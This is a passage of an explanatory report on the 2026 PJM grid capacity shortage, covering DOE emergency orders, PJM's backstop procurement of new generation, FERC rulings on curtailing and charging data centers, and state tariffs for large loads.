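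A repeat of Winter Storm Elliott would be much harder to manage. During that storm, in December 2022, about 46,000 megawatts of generation failed or was unavailable. Outages on that scale would leave roughly 136,000 megawatts this winter, about 11,000 less than the forecast peak. Ending exports would not close that gap, and demand response provided only about half that amount in July. PJM could avoid blackouts only if it imported power, used backup generators or was lucky enough that the worst generator outages did not coincide with peak demand.

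### Emergency orders from the Energy Department

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order plants to run, or electricity to flow, when a sudden rise in demand or a shortage creates an emergency. The Department of Energy has used this authority in PJM's region in two different ways.

The Department of Energy has ordered old plants to stay available. Its May 2025 order for two units at Constellation's Eddystone plant in Pennsylvania originally covered only that summer. In August 2026, the department told PJM and Constellation to keep the units available until November 20, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

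PJM also asked the department to renew an emergency order from May 2026 covering a unit at the Wagner plant near Baltimore. By August 4 the unit had no permitted running hours left, and without a renewal it would have had to shut down.

The department also uses the law in short emergencies. Before the July heat wave, PJM asked for permission to run power plants beyond their environmental permits and, as a last resort, to make large customers use backup generators. The department granted these requests in two separate orders on June 30, then included both permissions in each of its orders of July 14 and September 1.

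| Order | In effect until | Plants that ran beyond their permit limits | Backup generators used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 (two orders, later extended) | July 6 for plants, July 7 for backup generators | 17 plants, about 3,250 MW | No |
| July 14 | July 21 | 20 plants, about 5,470 MW | No |
| September 1 | September 8 | Some | No |

The megawatt figures overstate the waivers' importance at any one moment because they add up the capacity of every unit that exceeded a limit at some point, even if the units did so at different times. In the second heat wave, 23 units ran beyond their limits for a total of 692 hours (Dajewski, 2026, *July Hot Weather Operations*). In the first, 94 smaller units did so for a total of 1,107 hours.

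For backup generators, PJM defined a large customer as one with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at a single site. In June, Bryson (2026) asked the department in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* to confirm that utilities could disconnect these customers from the grid if necessary. The July 3 version of the order exempted generators at hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants and other essential services. It also barred the backup generators it covered from counting as capacity, so they can't fill the gap left by the auctions.

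By mid-October, the Department of Energy had authorized the use of backup generators nine times in 2026, but as of November 5 PJM had never used them. So nobody knows how well the plan would work, including whether dozens of data centers could switch to backup power within 15 minutes. The department issued another emergency order for the region on November 10, according to its *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026).

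### Who paid

Customers across the region are paying to keep Eddystone open under a plan FERC approved in 2025. They also paid for the July demand reductions through their capacity charges.

PJM has not used the backup generators, so there are no emergency fuel costs to recover. If it does use them, the July 3 order allows those costs to be recovered through rates filed with FERC, which could pass them on to other customers. The pollution waivers let plants exceed their permit limits on pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and people living nearby breathe more of these pollutants when that happens.

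## The plan for a one-time purchase of new power supply

On January 16, 2026, the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states asked PJM to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. They wanted developers to have 15 years of guaranteed income, paid for by data centers. The goal was more than $15 billion of new generation, according to the American Public Power Association. PJM estimates that a large new plant costs $2.5 billion, so $15 billion would pay for about six.

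The request had no legal force, but on the same day PJM's board told its staff to plan a one-time purchase of new capacity, which PJM calls a backstop procurement.

According to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM's existing backstop rule applies only after three auctions in a row fail to secure enough supply. Only one auction had fallen short by then, and a third shortfall could not come before December 2026, so PJM needed new rules to act sooner.

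### How the plan changed

PJM's first version of the plan, published in April, was more than twice as large as the one it later filed. The April version called for about 14,900 megawatts to serve data centers and other large customers due to open by summer 2029, according to Utility Dive. From September 2026 to March 2027, those customers could sign private contracts with developers. PJM would then hold an auction for the remaining supply.

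FERC chair Laura Swett said she was "perplexed" by the March date, because the White House and the governors had asked for September. In May, PJM's board moved the auction to September. The board's chair, Paula Conboy, wrote that waiting until 2027 "presents a heightened reliability risk" (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*).

The board also narrowed the plan so that PJM would buy only enough supply to fill the gap left by the 2028/29 capacity auction, rather than enough for all the large customers expected by 2029.

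PJM's members preferred a voluntary plan, in which companies would choose how much capacity to sign up for. It won more than two-thirds of the weighted vote. Conboy said in July that the board had rejected it because companies might not sign up for enough to fill the gap. PJM filed its own plan with FERC on July 31.

| Version | Start of bidding | Target |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | March 2027 | About 14,900 MW, including private contracts |
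| May 2026 | September 2026 | The 2028/29 shortfall, which Jefferies estimated at about 9,000 MW |
| July 2026 | September 30, 2026 | 6,831 MW, minus reductions |
| October 2026 | March 1, 2027 | About 6,800 MW, to be recalculated |

### What PJM would buy

The July design is set out in PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). PJM would start from the 6,831-megawatt shortfall and subtract three kinds of resources, so that customers don't pay twice to cover the same demand:

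- new supply that data centers or their suppliers have already secured under signed contracts
- new supply that utilities have added through approved long-term resource plans
- cuts in demand that data centers have committed to make

To encourage private contracts, PJM hired Charles River Associates to match data centers with developers, a process it expected to take six to nine months. Developers who don't find a customer can bid in PJM's purchase, but once they bid, they can't leave to sign a private contract.

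Only new capacity qualifies, and it must be available by June 1, 2032. New demand response is eligible too, but the company offering it must already have contracts with specific sites for the full 15 years. Few factories are likely to commit that far ahead.

PJM would rank eligible offers by the first year the developer can supply capacity, and then by price. Suppose one developer offers capacity from 2028/29 at $600 per megawatt-day and another offers it from 2030/31 at $350. PJM would take the $600 offer first. Putting the earlier date first helps with the shortage sooner, but it can make the purchase much more expensive.

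Each winning seller would receive the price it asked for, whereas the regular auction pays every seller in an area the same price. The limit of $555 per megawatt-day applies to the average of all the winning offers. PJM could therefore buy 100 megawatts at $700 if it also bought 100 megawatts at $400, for an average of $550.

All contracts would end in May 2043, so a plant that starts operating late would get a shorter contract. A new gas plant takes 44 months to develop. If a developer won a contract in May 2027 and only then began work, the plant would be ready around January 2031. It would miss at least the first two delivery years, including the year whose shortfall was used to set the target. Upgrades, batteries and projects already under way are more likely to be ready in time.

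A late developer would pay 20% of its contract price for each megawatt it fails to deliver. For 100 megawatts at $500 per megawatt-day, that comes to $3.65 million a year. PJM would cancel the contract after three years of delay, so the developer would owe at most about $11 million, the same amount it must post as collateral when it bids. It would owe nothing if late work on the grid were the only cause of the delay.

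Developers also bear the risk that PJM lowers their plant's accreditation rating. If a gas plant's rating drops from 78% to 75%, as happened between the last two sets of ratings, PJM pays for fewer megawatts.

### What it could cost

If PJM filled the whole target at the average price limit, the contracts would be worth:

- 6,831 × $555 × 365 = about $1.38 billion a year
- $1.38 billion × 15 = about $21 billion over the full term

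This is the maximum gross cost, which would apply if every megawatt were available from June 2028. If all of the supply arrived in June 2031 instead, the total would be about $16.6 billion.

Most of the money could come from the regular capacity market. Plants with backstop contracts must offer their capacity there at $0, so PJM will almost certainly select them, and they receive the auction price. The contract covers the difference between the auction price and the price promised to the developer. A plant with a $500 contract would get $325 from the auction and $175 from the contract. If the auction price rose to $600, a standard contract of this type would require the plant to pay back $100.

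The table shows what the contracts would add at different auction prices, assuming the full 6,831 megawatts at an average of $555.

| Regular auction price per megawatt-day | Contract payment per megawatt-day | Contract payments per year |
|---|---|---|
| $555 | $0 | $0 |
| $325 (2028/29) | $230 | $573 million |
| $175 (the current price floor) | $380 | $947 million |
| $28.92 (2024/25) | $526 | $1.31 billion |

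The offset affects how the cost is divided among customers but does not lower the total they pay. At $325, they would pay about $810 million a year for this capacity through their regular capacity charges and $573 million through the contracts. PJM spreads regular capacity charges across the region but would charge the contract payments mainly to areas where demand is growing fastest.

The cost to a household would be fairly small. If PJM spread the $573 million evenly over all participating demand, a household responsible for 1.5 kilowatts of capacity would pay about 50 cents a month, or about $1.20 with the extra regular capacity charges. Households in fast-growing areas could pay several times the 50 cents if their state did not make data centers pay the cost.

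The new capacity could also pay for itself by lowering the regular auction price. If PJM buys as much capacity as it did for 2028/29, a drop of about $12 per megawatt-day would save customers as much as the contracts cost. But customers can't get these savings while a capacity shortage keeps the price at the cap.

### FERC's ruling in September

FERC ruled on September 29, the day before PJM planned to start accepting offers. PJM says FERC "largely accepted" the plan but suspended it for five months to settle certain topics (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026). *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026) describes the plan as "only partially approved" and reports that FERC focused on who would pay.

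PJM's later changes help reconcile these accounts. It rewrote the rules for dividing the cost, for the collateral that retail suppliers must provide, and for suppliers that leave PJM, but kept the contracts of up to 15 years and the $555 limit. FERC therefore seems to have objected mainly to how customers would pay for the new plants, and much less to PJM buying them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers* (2026) likewise says FERC recommended new rules on cost allocation, along with other reforms.

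The five-month suspension, the longest the Federal Power Act allows for this kind of filing, made PJM's timetable impossible. PJM had intended to choose the winners by December 2, a week before its next capacity auction. Its new starting date is March 1, just after the suspension ends.

### Why it is hard to charge data centers

PJM can bill electricity suppliers but not data centers, so its July plan divided the cost in two steps.

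First, PJM would divide the cost among utility areas according to how much demand in each was expected to grow between summer 2026 and summer 2028 in its January 2026 forecast. Each area's share would stay fixed for 15 years. Each utility would then tell PJM how to divide its area's share among suppliers, ideally so that those serving new data centers paid. If a utility did not, PJM would charge everyone in the area, including households, in proportion to their use at peak times.

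Suppose an area accounts for 10% of the forecast growth because its utility expects a large data center. At the current auction price, the area would pay about $57 million a year until 2043. If the developer cancelled the data center, the area would still owe the same share, and its other customers would have to pay it.

PJM's board had warned about the second step in May, urging states to write rules immediately because without them it was "unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned". The July plan still depended on the states (American Public Power Association, 2026). Thirteen states and Washington, D.C. would have had only a few months to act before PJM signed the contracts.

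### The revised plan

PJM filed an amended plan on October 29 that would divide the cost according to growth in large loads alone, measured from the actual summer peak in 2026 to the forecast for 2028/29. Utilities would have to report which of their large projects are firm. Areas would no longer pay more because of demand growth from new homes or electric vehicles.

This ties the cost more closely to data centers, but it still relies on a forecast that may be wrong. PJM did not say in its announcement whether each area's share would stay fixed until 2043, or who would pay in states without rules for charging data centers.

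PJM also lowered the collateral it would require from retail suppliers. In July it had asked for $1.5 million per megawatt, or about $10.2 billion for the full target. At the current auction price, the contract payments would total about $8.6 billion over 15 years. Suppliers would have had to guarantee more than they were likely to owe, and they would probably have passed the cost of the guarantee on to customers. The consultancy ICF concluded that the revised plan reduces the risks for utilities, according to Howland.

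A supplier that leaves PJM would still owe its payments until the contracts end. This would make it harder for a state or utility to avoid the cost by leaving, as some have threatened to do.

In July, PJM offered to exempt municipal utilities and cooperatives that could show they had no way to charge the cost to data centers, if their governor, their regulator and the data center agreed. PJM later removed this exemption, so these utilities would now have to find a way to charge data centers or bill their other customers.

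The new schedule is:

1. Before March 1, 2027, utilities report their updated large loads.
2. From March 1 to March 28, developers submit offers.
3. On April 28, PJM sets the final target and determines how much it will buy.
4. On May 10, PJM announces the results.

PJM still needs FERC's approval for the changes. FERC normally has 60 days to rule on such a filing, so its decision would come in late December. By then, the December capacity auction may have produced a third shortfall in a row, which would activate the old backstop rule as well. The delay has used up most of the time PJM hoped to gain with a new rule.

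### Why the purchase may shrink to 630 megawatts

Jefferies estimates that PJM may need as little as 630 megawatts because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads. For lower forecasts alone to reduce the target to that level, PJM's forecast peak for 2028/29 would have to fall by about 6,600 megawatts, or 4%. Private contracts for new supply would reduce the target further.

At that size, PJM would buy the equivalent of one gas plant of about 800 megawatts. The maximum gross cost would fall to $128 million a year, or $1.9 billion over 15 years.

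If the data centers are not coming by 2028, the region doesn't need the capacity that year, so a smaller target would not mean that the purchase had failed. But if they are only delayed, the shortage could return after PJM has made the one purchase the plan allows.

The uncertainty is also a problem for developers, who must submit offers by March 28, a month before PJM decides how much it will buy. A developer offering 500 megawatts at $500 per megawatt-day would have to provide about $55 million in collateral without knowing whether PJM would buy 6,800 megawatts or 630. PJM returns the collateral to losing bidders, but some developers may decide that a private contract is a better use of their time.

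PJM's decision to recalculate the target is sensible, but it is somewhat inconsistent with its refusal to delay the December auction until it had a new forecast. PJM gave the price cap as a reason not to wait, but the cap does not apply to the backstop purchase, where every megawatt removed from the target saves money directly.

### Financing new plants without overbuying

The best argument for the contracts is that they direct money to new supply. Removing the price cap from the July auction would have cost customers $13.3 billion for only 77 more megawatts. The backstop purchase would offer developers an average of up to $555, about the same as the uncapped price, but only for new capacity. Even at the maximum gross cost, customers would pay about a tenth as much as they would have for removing the cap, and could get 6,831 megawatts, though most of it would come online later.

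Lenders also face much less risk when a plant's capacity price is fixed for more than a decade instead of a single year, although the developer would still have to estimate its earnings from selling energy.

Financing is only one obstacle, however. PJM decided against a special interconnection process for the winners, so a project without an interconnection agreement must go through the normal queue. The contracts will probably help most with projects that PJM has already approved but developers can't finance, though PJM hasn't said how many such projects there are.

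The main argument against the purchase is that customers could pay until 2043 for plants built to serve data centers that never open. The payments would also be highest when the plants were least needed. If demand fell and the auction price returned to its 2024/25 level, the contracts for the full target would cost $1.31 billion a year, more than twice what they would cost at today's price. Much of that money would be wasted, because the auction price would have fallen without the contracts. Customers would still pay far less for capacity overall, because the regular auction would be much cheaper.

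If PJM buys too little new supply, the region's reserves would stay thin for longer, and the capacity price would probably stay at the cap or rise well above it once the cap expires. At 2028/29 volumes, every $10 increase in the auction price costs customers about $500 million a year, nearly as much as the contracts would cost at the current price. Buying moderately too much may therefore cost customers less than a long shortage, especially if PJM bases its target on the newest forecasts.

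That argument holds for customers as a group, but not necessarily for each of them. A data center that signs its own contract takes the risk that it won't need the power. Under the members' voluntary plan, the companies that signed up would have decided whether to buy. PJM's plan makes it more certain that someone will build the plants, but it puts the risk of a bad forecast on retail suppliers. Those suppliers' other customers are protected only if their state makes data centers pay even when they use less power than they requested.

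## Rules for connecting data centers and charging them for the grid

A new data center in PJM's territory can connect once the transmission lines can serve it, even if the region doesn't have enough capacity for everyone. All customers then share the smaller reserves. In 2026, FERC rejected two attempts to change this. The market monitor wanted data centers to wait until there was enough supply for them. PJM wanted to let them connect but cut their power first in a shortage unless they had brought new generation.

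### The market monitor's proposal

During PJM's 2025 talks on data centers, Monitoring Analytics proposed a queue for large loads, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint*. Under the proposal, a data center could not have started operating until the region had the capacity and transmission to serve it. The firm filed a complaint with FERC on November 25, 2025. It argued that PJM should connect only the large loads it could serve reliably, and that PJM's failure to clarify and enforce its existing rules was unjust, according to a summary from New York's reliability council, NYSRC (2026).

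State consumer advocates supported the monitor's complaint. At the time, PJM projected about 50,000 megawatts of new data center demand by 2032, four times Maryland's entire demand. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel thought it highly unlikely that developers could build enough power plants in time. Groups representing data centers and power plant owners asked FERC to dismiss the complaint. PJM objected that the monitor was really asking for a ruling that would limit PJM's choices while it was still working on its own plan.

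By early April 2026, FERC had denied the complaint on procedural grounds because the monitor had not proved the existing rules unjust, which Section 206 requires it to do. FERC's chair, Laura Swett, responded that FERC "does not issue advisory opinions" when it has no specific rule change to consider, Energy Central reported. FERC also wrote that its decision was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues" in the complaint. It did not rule on whether making data centers wait would be lawful, so PJM could still propose it.

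The monitor's approach would have protected existing customers most directly, because no large customer could have connected if doing so would have made a shortage worse. But the region is already short of power and new gas plants are slow to build, so data centers could have waited years. Many may not need to wait, because PJM calls on demand response on only a handful of days a year. A data center that could run on its own generators on those days would add much less to the shortage.

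### PJM's plan to cut new data centers first

PJM changed its mind more than once about whether power cuts to data centers should be compulsory. On October 1, 2025, it made them voluntary, a decision the climate group Evergreen Action criticized in *PJM Caves to Industry Pressure, Puts Consumers on Hook for Data Centers* (2025). In January 2026, PJM's board decided that data centers without their own new supply should lose power before the public does. NRDC's *PJM Board Announces Final Proposal to Address Data Center Demand* traces that rule to a proposal from NRDC and more than 100 state legislators.

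PJM filed the detailed plan with FERC on August 13, 2026, under the name Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) sets out how it would have worked:

1. Utilities register every site with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. Any demand added after June 1, 2027 counts as new, so a 30-megawatt site that grows to 60 has 30 new megawatts.
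2. PJM adds up the new demand that has no new capacity behind it and compares the total with the region's capacity shortfall. The smaller of the two is the most it can cut.
3. PJM divides that amount among utility areas. Each utility, together with its state, chooses which customers to cut.
4. When supplies run short, PJM orders the cuts before it calls on most paid demand response. Utilities have 10 minutes to carry them out, and data centers can switch to backup generators where their permits allow it.

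Suppose the region is 6,000 megawatts short and has 8,000 megawatts of new large loads without new capacity. PJM could cut up to 6,000 megawatts of that load. An area with a quarter of those loads would be responsible for up to 1,500 megawatts of the cut, although PJM would order only as much as it needed at the time.

Data centers would have received a payment for each cut, at half the rate for the most serious emergencies. PJM proposed to collect the money from the customers who benefited, so households could have ended up paying data centers to use less power. Conboy let the states decide who would pay and whether data centers could give up the payment.

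### Bringing new generation

A company could avoid the cuts by supplying enough new capacity to cover its data center. New plants, upgrades, batteries and new demand response would have counted, but an old plant whose owner had postponed its retirement would not. Under the 2028/29 requirement, a 100-megawatt data center would need about 94 megawatts of accredited capacity. Supplying that would take roughly 120 megawatts of combined-cycle gas, 160 of four-hour batteries or 940 of solar.

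PJM would have checked that the capacity was large enough only in the first year. If the plant's accreditation later fell, as solar's recently did, the company would not have had to add capacity. The company would also have kept its exemption if the plant broke down during an emergency, though the plant's owner could still have faced penalties.

The new capacity could have been anywhere in PJM's territory, so a plant near Chicago could have exempted a data center in Virginia. PJM argued that its transmission planning ensures power can reach customers across the region. But limits on local lines sometimes force PJM to cut demand in one area, as they did in May 2026, and a distant plant might not help. States could have added their own location rules.

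From 2029/30, the plan would also have kept any large loads beyond those in the 2028/29 forecast out of PJM's capacity auctions until they had new capacity to offer. These loads would then not have raised the capacity price for existing customers.

### Why FERC rejected most of the plan

On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected the rules on cuts and on bringing new capacity. It found that they intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

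The objection about state authority arises because data centers usually buy electricity as retail customers, and the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, quotes FERC as writing that several provisions appeared to "place obligations directly on eligible new large loads" and would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

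PJM had tried to avoid this problem by assigning power cuts to utility areas and letting utilities and states choose which customers to cut off. Some of its members had wanted it to take more responsibility, but PJM did not want a fight over jurisdiction, according to Canary Media. FERC's ruling suggests that the compromise did not go far enough, because PJM's rules still determined which kinds of customers would lose power first, though not which individual customers.

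The Federal Power Act also bars rules that treat similar customers differently without a good reason. Under PJM's plan, a 60-megawatt data center that opened in July 2027 could lose power before an identical one that opened in May. PJM justified this by saying that the later one had connected when the region was already short of capacity. FERC's finding was tentative, so a better-supported plan might pass this test, but it would still have to deal with the limits on federal authority.

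FERC accepted the 50-megawatt definition of a large load and the registry, which took effect on October 12. That still helps states that want to charge data centers for the costs they cause. Days earlier, the Energy Department had told FERC that tracking whether projects open, shrink or disappear could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

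The ruling also weakened PJM's case for going ahead with the December auction. Mills had refused to consider a lower demand figure partly because of the plan to leave out new large loads. If those loads account for all of the growth in the forecast peak since the 2028/29 auction, leaving them out would have lowered the reliability requirement by about 5,500 megawatts.

### What came next

PJM can file a revised plan. Its November proposal for faster studies could help data centers and power plants connect sooner, but it doesn't settle who loses power if the data centers connect before the plants do.

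PJM can still order large customers onto their backup generators with the Energy Department's permission, but normally only after it has called on customers who are paid to cut their use. The rejected plan would have called on data centers before most of the factories and other businesses that have agreed to such cuts.

The decision leaves cuts to data centers' power largely up to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). The states may not be ready to take this on. In July, before the ruling, Clara Summers of Illinois's Citizens Utility Board said that "no state that I know of yet is completely prepared" to carry out PJM's plan. Her group supports a state bill, the POWER Act, that could lay some of the groundwork. Inside Climate News reported that Maryland's Office of People's Counsel argues a new state law already lets regulators require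 data centers to join programs that reduce demand.

### The data centers' side

Data center companies had good reasons to object to PJM's terms. They would have had 10 minutes to cut their power use, while paid demand response customers get 30 minutes to two hours. PJM would also have counted the power they gave up as part of their peak demand when it calculated capacity charges, so a data center could have paid for capacity even though it was among the first to lose power. Only sites of 50 megawatts or more would have lost power first, although any new customer adds to a shortage, including a 49-megawatt data center or a large group of new homes.

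The payments for cutting demand would have offset some of this. Starting with data centers is also practical, because a utility can cut demand by 500 megawatts much faster at a few large sites than in hundreds of thousands of homes.

Some companies are already paying for new supply. In March 2026, major technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to "provide for their own power needs". The pledge is voluntary and has no legal force, according to Inside Climate News' *FERC Order Bolsters Maryland Case Against Billions in Data Center Grid Costs*. In October, Google agreed to buy 20 years of output from 890 megawatts of upgrades at Constellation's nuclear plants.

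The upgrades would add more than all the new capacity in the July 2026 auction, and Constellation plans to spend more than $4.3 billion on them. But Google also agreed to buy 2,700 megawatts from Constellation's existing plants, which adds no supply. Only a quarter of the combined 3,590 megawatts is new, and the last of the new capacity is not due until the end of 2032.

The companies' best argument is that data centers can be flexible in their use of the grid. FERC commissioner Rosner (2026) said in *Commissioner Rosner's Remarks* that customers willing to limit their use of the grid can connect faster, with fewer grid upgrades and less generating capacity. PJM wanted to require data centers to limit their use, but FERC has approved a way for some of them to do so voluntarily.

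### Data centers beside power plants

A data center built next to a power plant can get most of its electricity without using the wider grid. Many developers prefer this arrangement, called co-location, because PJM has been slow to connect both plants and large customers. Before December 2025, PJM's rules were unclear about what such a data center should pay, and local transmission owners treated similar projects differently.

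On December 18, 2025, FERC found those rules unjust and unreasonable and told PJM to offer four kinds of service. The descriptions below draw on Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*.

| Service | What the data center gets | What it can save |
|---|---|---|
| Full network service | Firm supply for all its demand | Nothing; it pays for all its demand, including what the plant next door supplies |
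| Interim non-firm service | Power when the grid can spare it, until the upgrades for full service are finished | Time |
| Firm contract demand | Firm supply up to a fixed limit, with penalties for going over | Capacity and transmission charges above the limit |
| Non-firm contract demand | Power only when the grid can spare it | The capacity charge, and transmission charges when it isn't using the grid |

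Every co-located data center must still pay for certain services that keep the grid stable or restart it after a blackout.

Mondaq's *FERC Orders PJM to Revise Tariff to Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* gives the example of a 1,000-megawatt data center next to 900 megawatts of generation. The data center could choose to buy only 100 megawatts of firm service. At the 2028/29 price and requirement, it would pay about $11 million a year for capacity instead of $112 million. If the plant failed, the data center would have to cut its use or run its own generators.

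If the plant already exists, lost capacity revenue offsets that saving. In June 2026, FERC held that an existing plant must give up its right to sell capacity from the portion that serves such a data center (Stanisz, 2026, *Overview of June 18 Co-Located Load and Large Load Show Cause Orders*). A 900-megawatt nuclear plant would lose about $102 million a year in capacity payments, slightly more than the data center would save. Any overall gain for the two companies would have to come from lower transmission charges or an earlier connection.

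Putting a data center next to an existing plant does not ease the shortage either. The region would lose 864 accredited megawatts from the nuclear plant and have to supply the data center's other 100 megawatts. Its shortfall would grow by about 960 megawatts, compared with about 940 if the data center had connected in the usual way. With a new plant, the region would lose no existing capacity, and the shortfall would grow by only about 94 megawatts.

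FERC added some protections for other customers. A power plant can't withdraw its capacity until any grid upgrades needed for reliability are in service, and its owner must pay for those upgrades, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. A data center that chooses firm contract service must keep it for at least a year and can't switch between firm and non-firm service to take advantage of changes in capacity prices, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (2026).

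FERC also found that PJM's old rules for on-site generation had become unreasonable. Those rules let customers subtract the output of their own generators from the demand they paid for. FERC accepted a 50-megawatt limit on this practice and told PJM to give existing users time to adjust.

A data center that rarely draws power from the grid may pay very little under non-firm service, even though it still depends on the grid and other customers keep paying for the lines. In *Commissioner Chang's Concurrence*, the FERC commissioner therefore called for a minimum charge on the new services.

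### The June 2026 order on large loads

Most data centers are not next to power plants. On June 18, 2026, FERC gave PJM and five other grid operators 60 days to either show that their rules were reasonable without clear procedures for large loads or propose changes. FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer with peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site. It also wanted the other five operators to offer flexible services like those it had created in PJM.

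FERC asked for proposals but might impose its own rules if they fell short. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," commissioner David LaCerte said (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

PJM asked for 90 more days to meet parts of the June orders, and FERC issued its *Notice of Extension of Time* (2026) in August. In its November proposal, PJM concentrated on faster studies. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reported that other operators' proposals that month focused on flexible demand, rules for bringing new capacity and clearer costs. PJM's own attempt at rules for bringing new capacity had failed a month earlier.

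### Who pays for new transmission lines

Developers often pay for the upgrades needed to connect their own sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *PJM Tackling Data Center Demand Requires Federal, State Juggling*. But several data centers together can also require large new lines far from any of them, and PJM spreads the cost of those lines more widely.

PJM charges half the cost of its largest lines to every utility area in proportion to peak demand, and the other half to the areas it calculates will use the line. Suppose a $1 billion line mainly serves data centers in Virginia. An area elsewhere with 8% of the region's peak demand would owe $40 million of the shared half, even if it had no data centers and never used the line.

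After PJM divides transmission costs among areas, utilities generally recover their share from all their customers, so households can pay for part of a line that a nearby data center made necessary. Changing PJM's formula would protect Maryland from costs that originate in Virginia, but it would not protect Virginia households from their own utility's share.

Consumer advocates from five states objected that FERC's June order did not address who pays for these upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Maryland's advocate wrote in a letter to FERC that the commission "must fix PJM's unfair cost allocation methods". The office believes Marylanders could otherwise pay billions of dollars for lines that serve data centers in other states.

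Sharing some of the cost can be justified because a large line can make the whole region more reliable, and a new data center helps pay for lines that already exist. The second benefit depends on the data center opening and staying open, because a line takes decades to pay off.

Bills do not yet include much of this cost. Transmission costs rose far less than capacity costs in the first seven months of 2026, but transmission lines take years to build, so customers have probably not started paying for most of the lines PJM has recently approved.

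### Ohio's and Virginia's contracts for data centers

States can protect other customers by making data centers sign long contracts with minimum payments. Ohio's utility commission approved such terms for AEP Ohio in July 2025, and Virginia's approved them for Dominion that November.

| | AEP Ohio | Dominion (Virginia) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest customer covered | Just over 25 MW | 25 MW |
| Length of commitment | Up to 12 years, including 4 years to reach full demand | 14 years |
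| Minimum payment for the grid | 85% of contracted demand | 85% of contracted demand |
| Minimum payment for generation | None | 60% of contracted demand |
| Start | 2025 | January 2027 |

Under either contract, a data center that reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 50 must eventually pay for 85 megawatts of grid service. In Virginia it must also pay for 60 megawatts of generation. AEP Ohio's customers buy their electricity separately, so its contract protects other customers from the cost of unused wires but not from a higher capacity price.

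AEP Ohio also requires proof that a developer can afford its commitments, and charges an exit fee if the developer cancels. Data center companies objected that the terms singled out their industry, even though other large customers could also leave a utility with unused equipment. The commission justified treating data centers differently by citing the scale of their requests, which exceeded 30,000 megawatts.

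After the new terms took effect, those requests fell to about 13,000 megawatts. The drop is good evidence that many developers had asked for power without being ready to pay for it, though some may have moved their projects to other utilities. The new terms may also have helped lower PJM's January 2026 forecast for American Electric Power's zone, which includes AEP Ohio, but PJM had tightened its review too.

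Fewer speculative requests can lower everyone's costs because PJM then plans for less capacity and transmission. Nobody has yet shown how much AEP Ohio's terms have saved households, and Dominion's terms do not take effect until January 2027.
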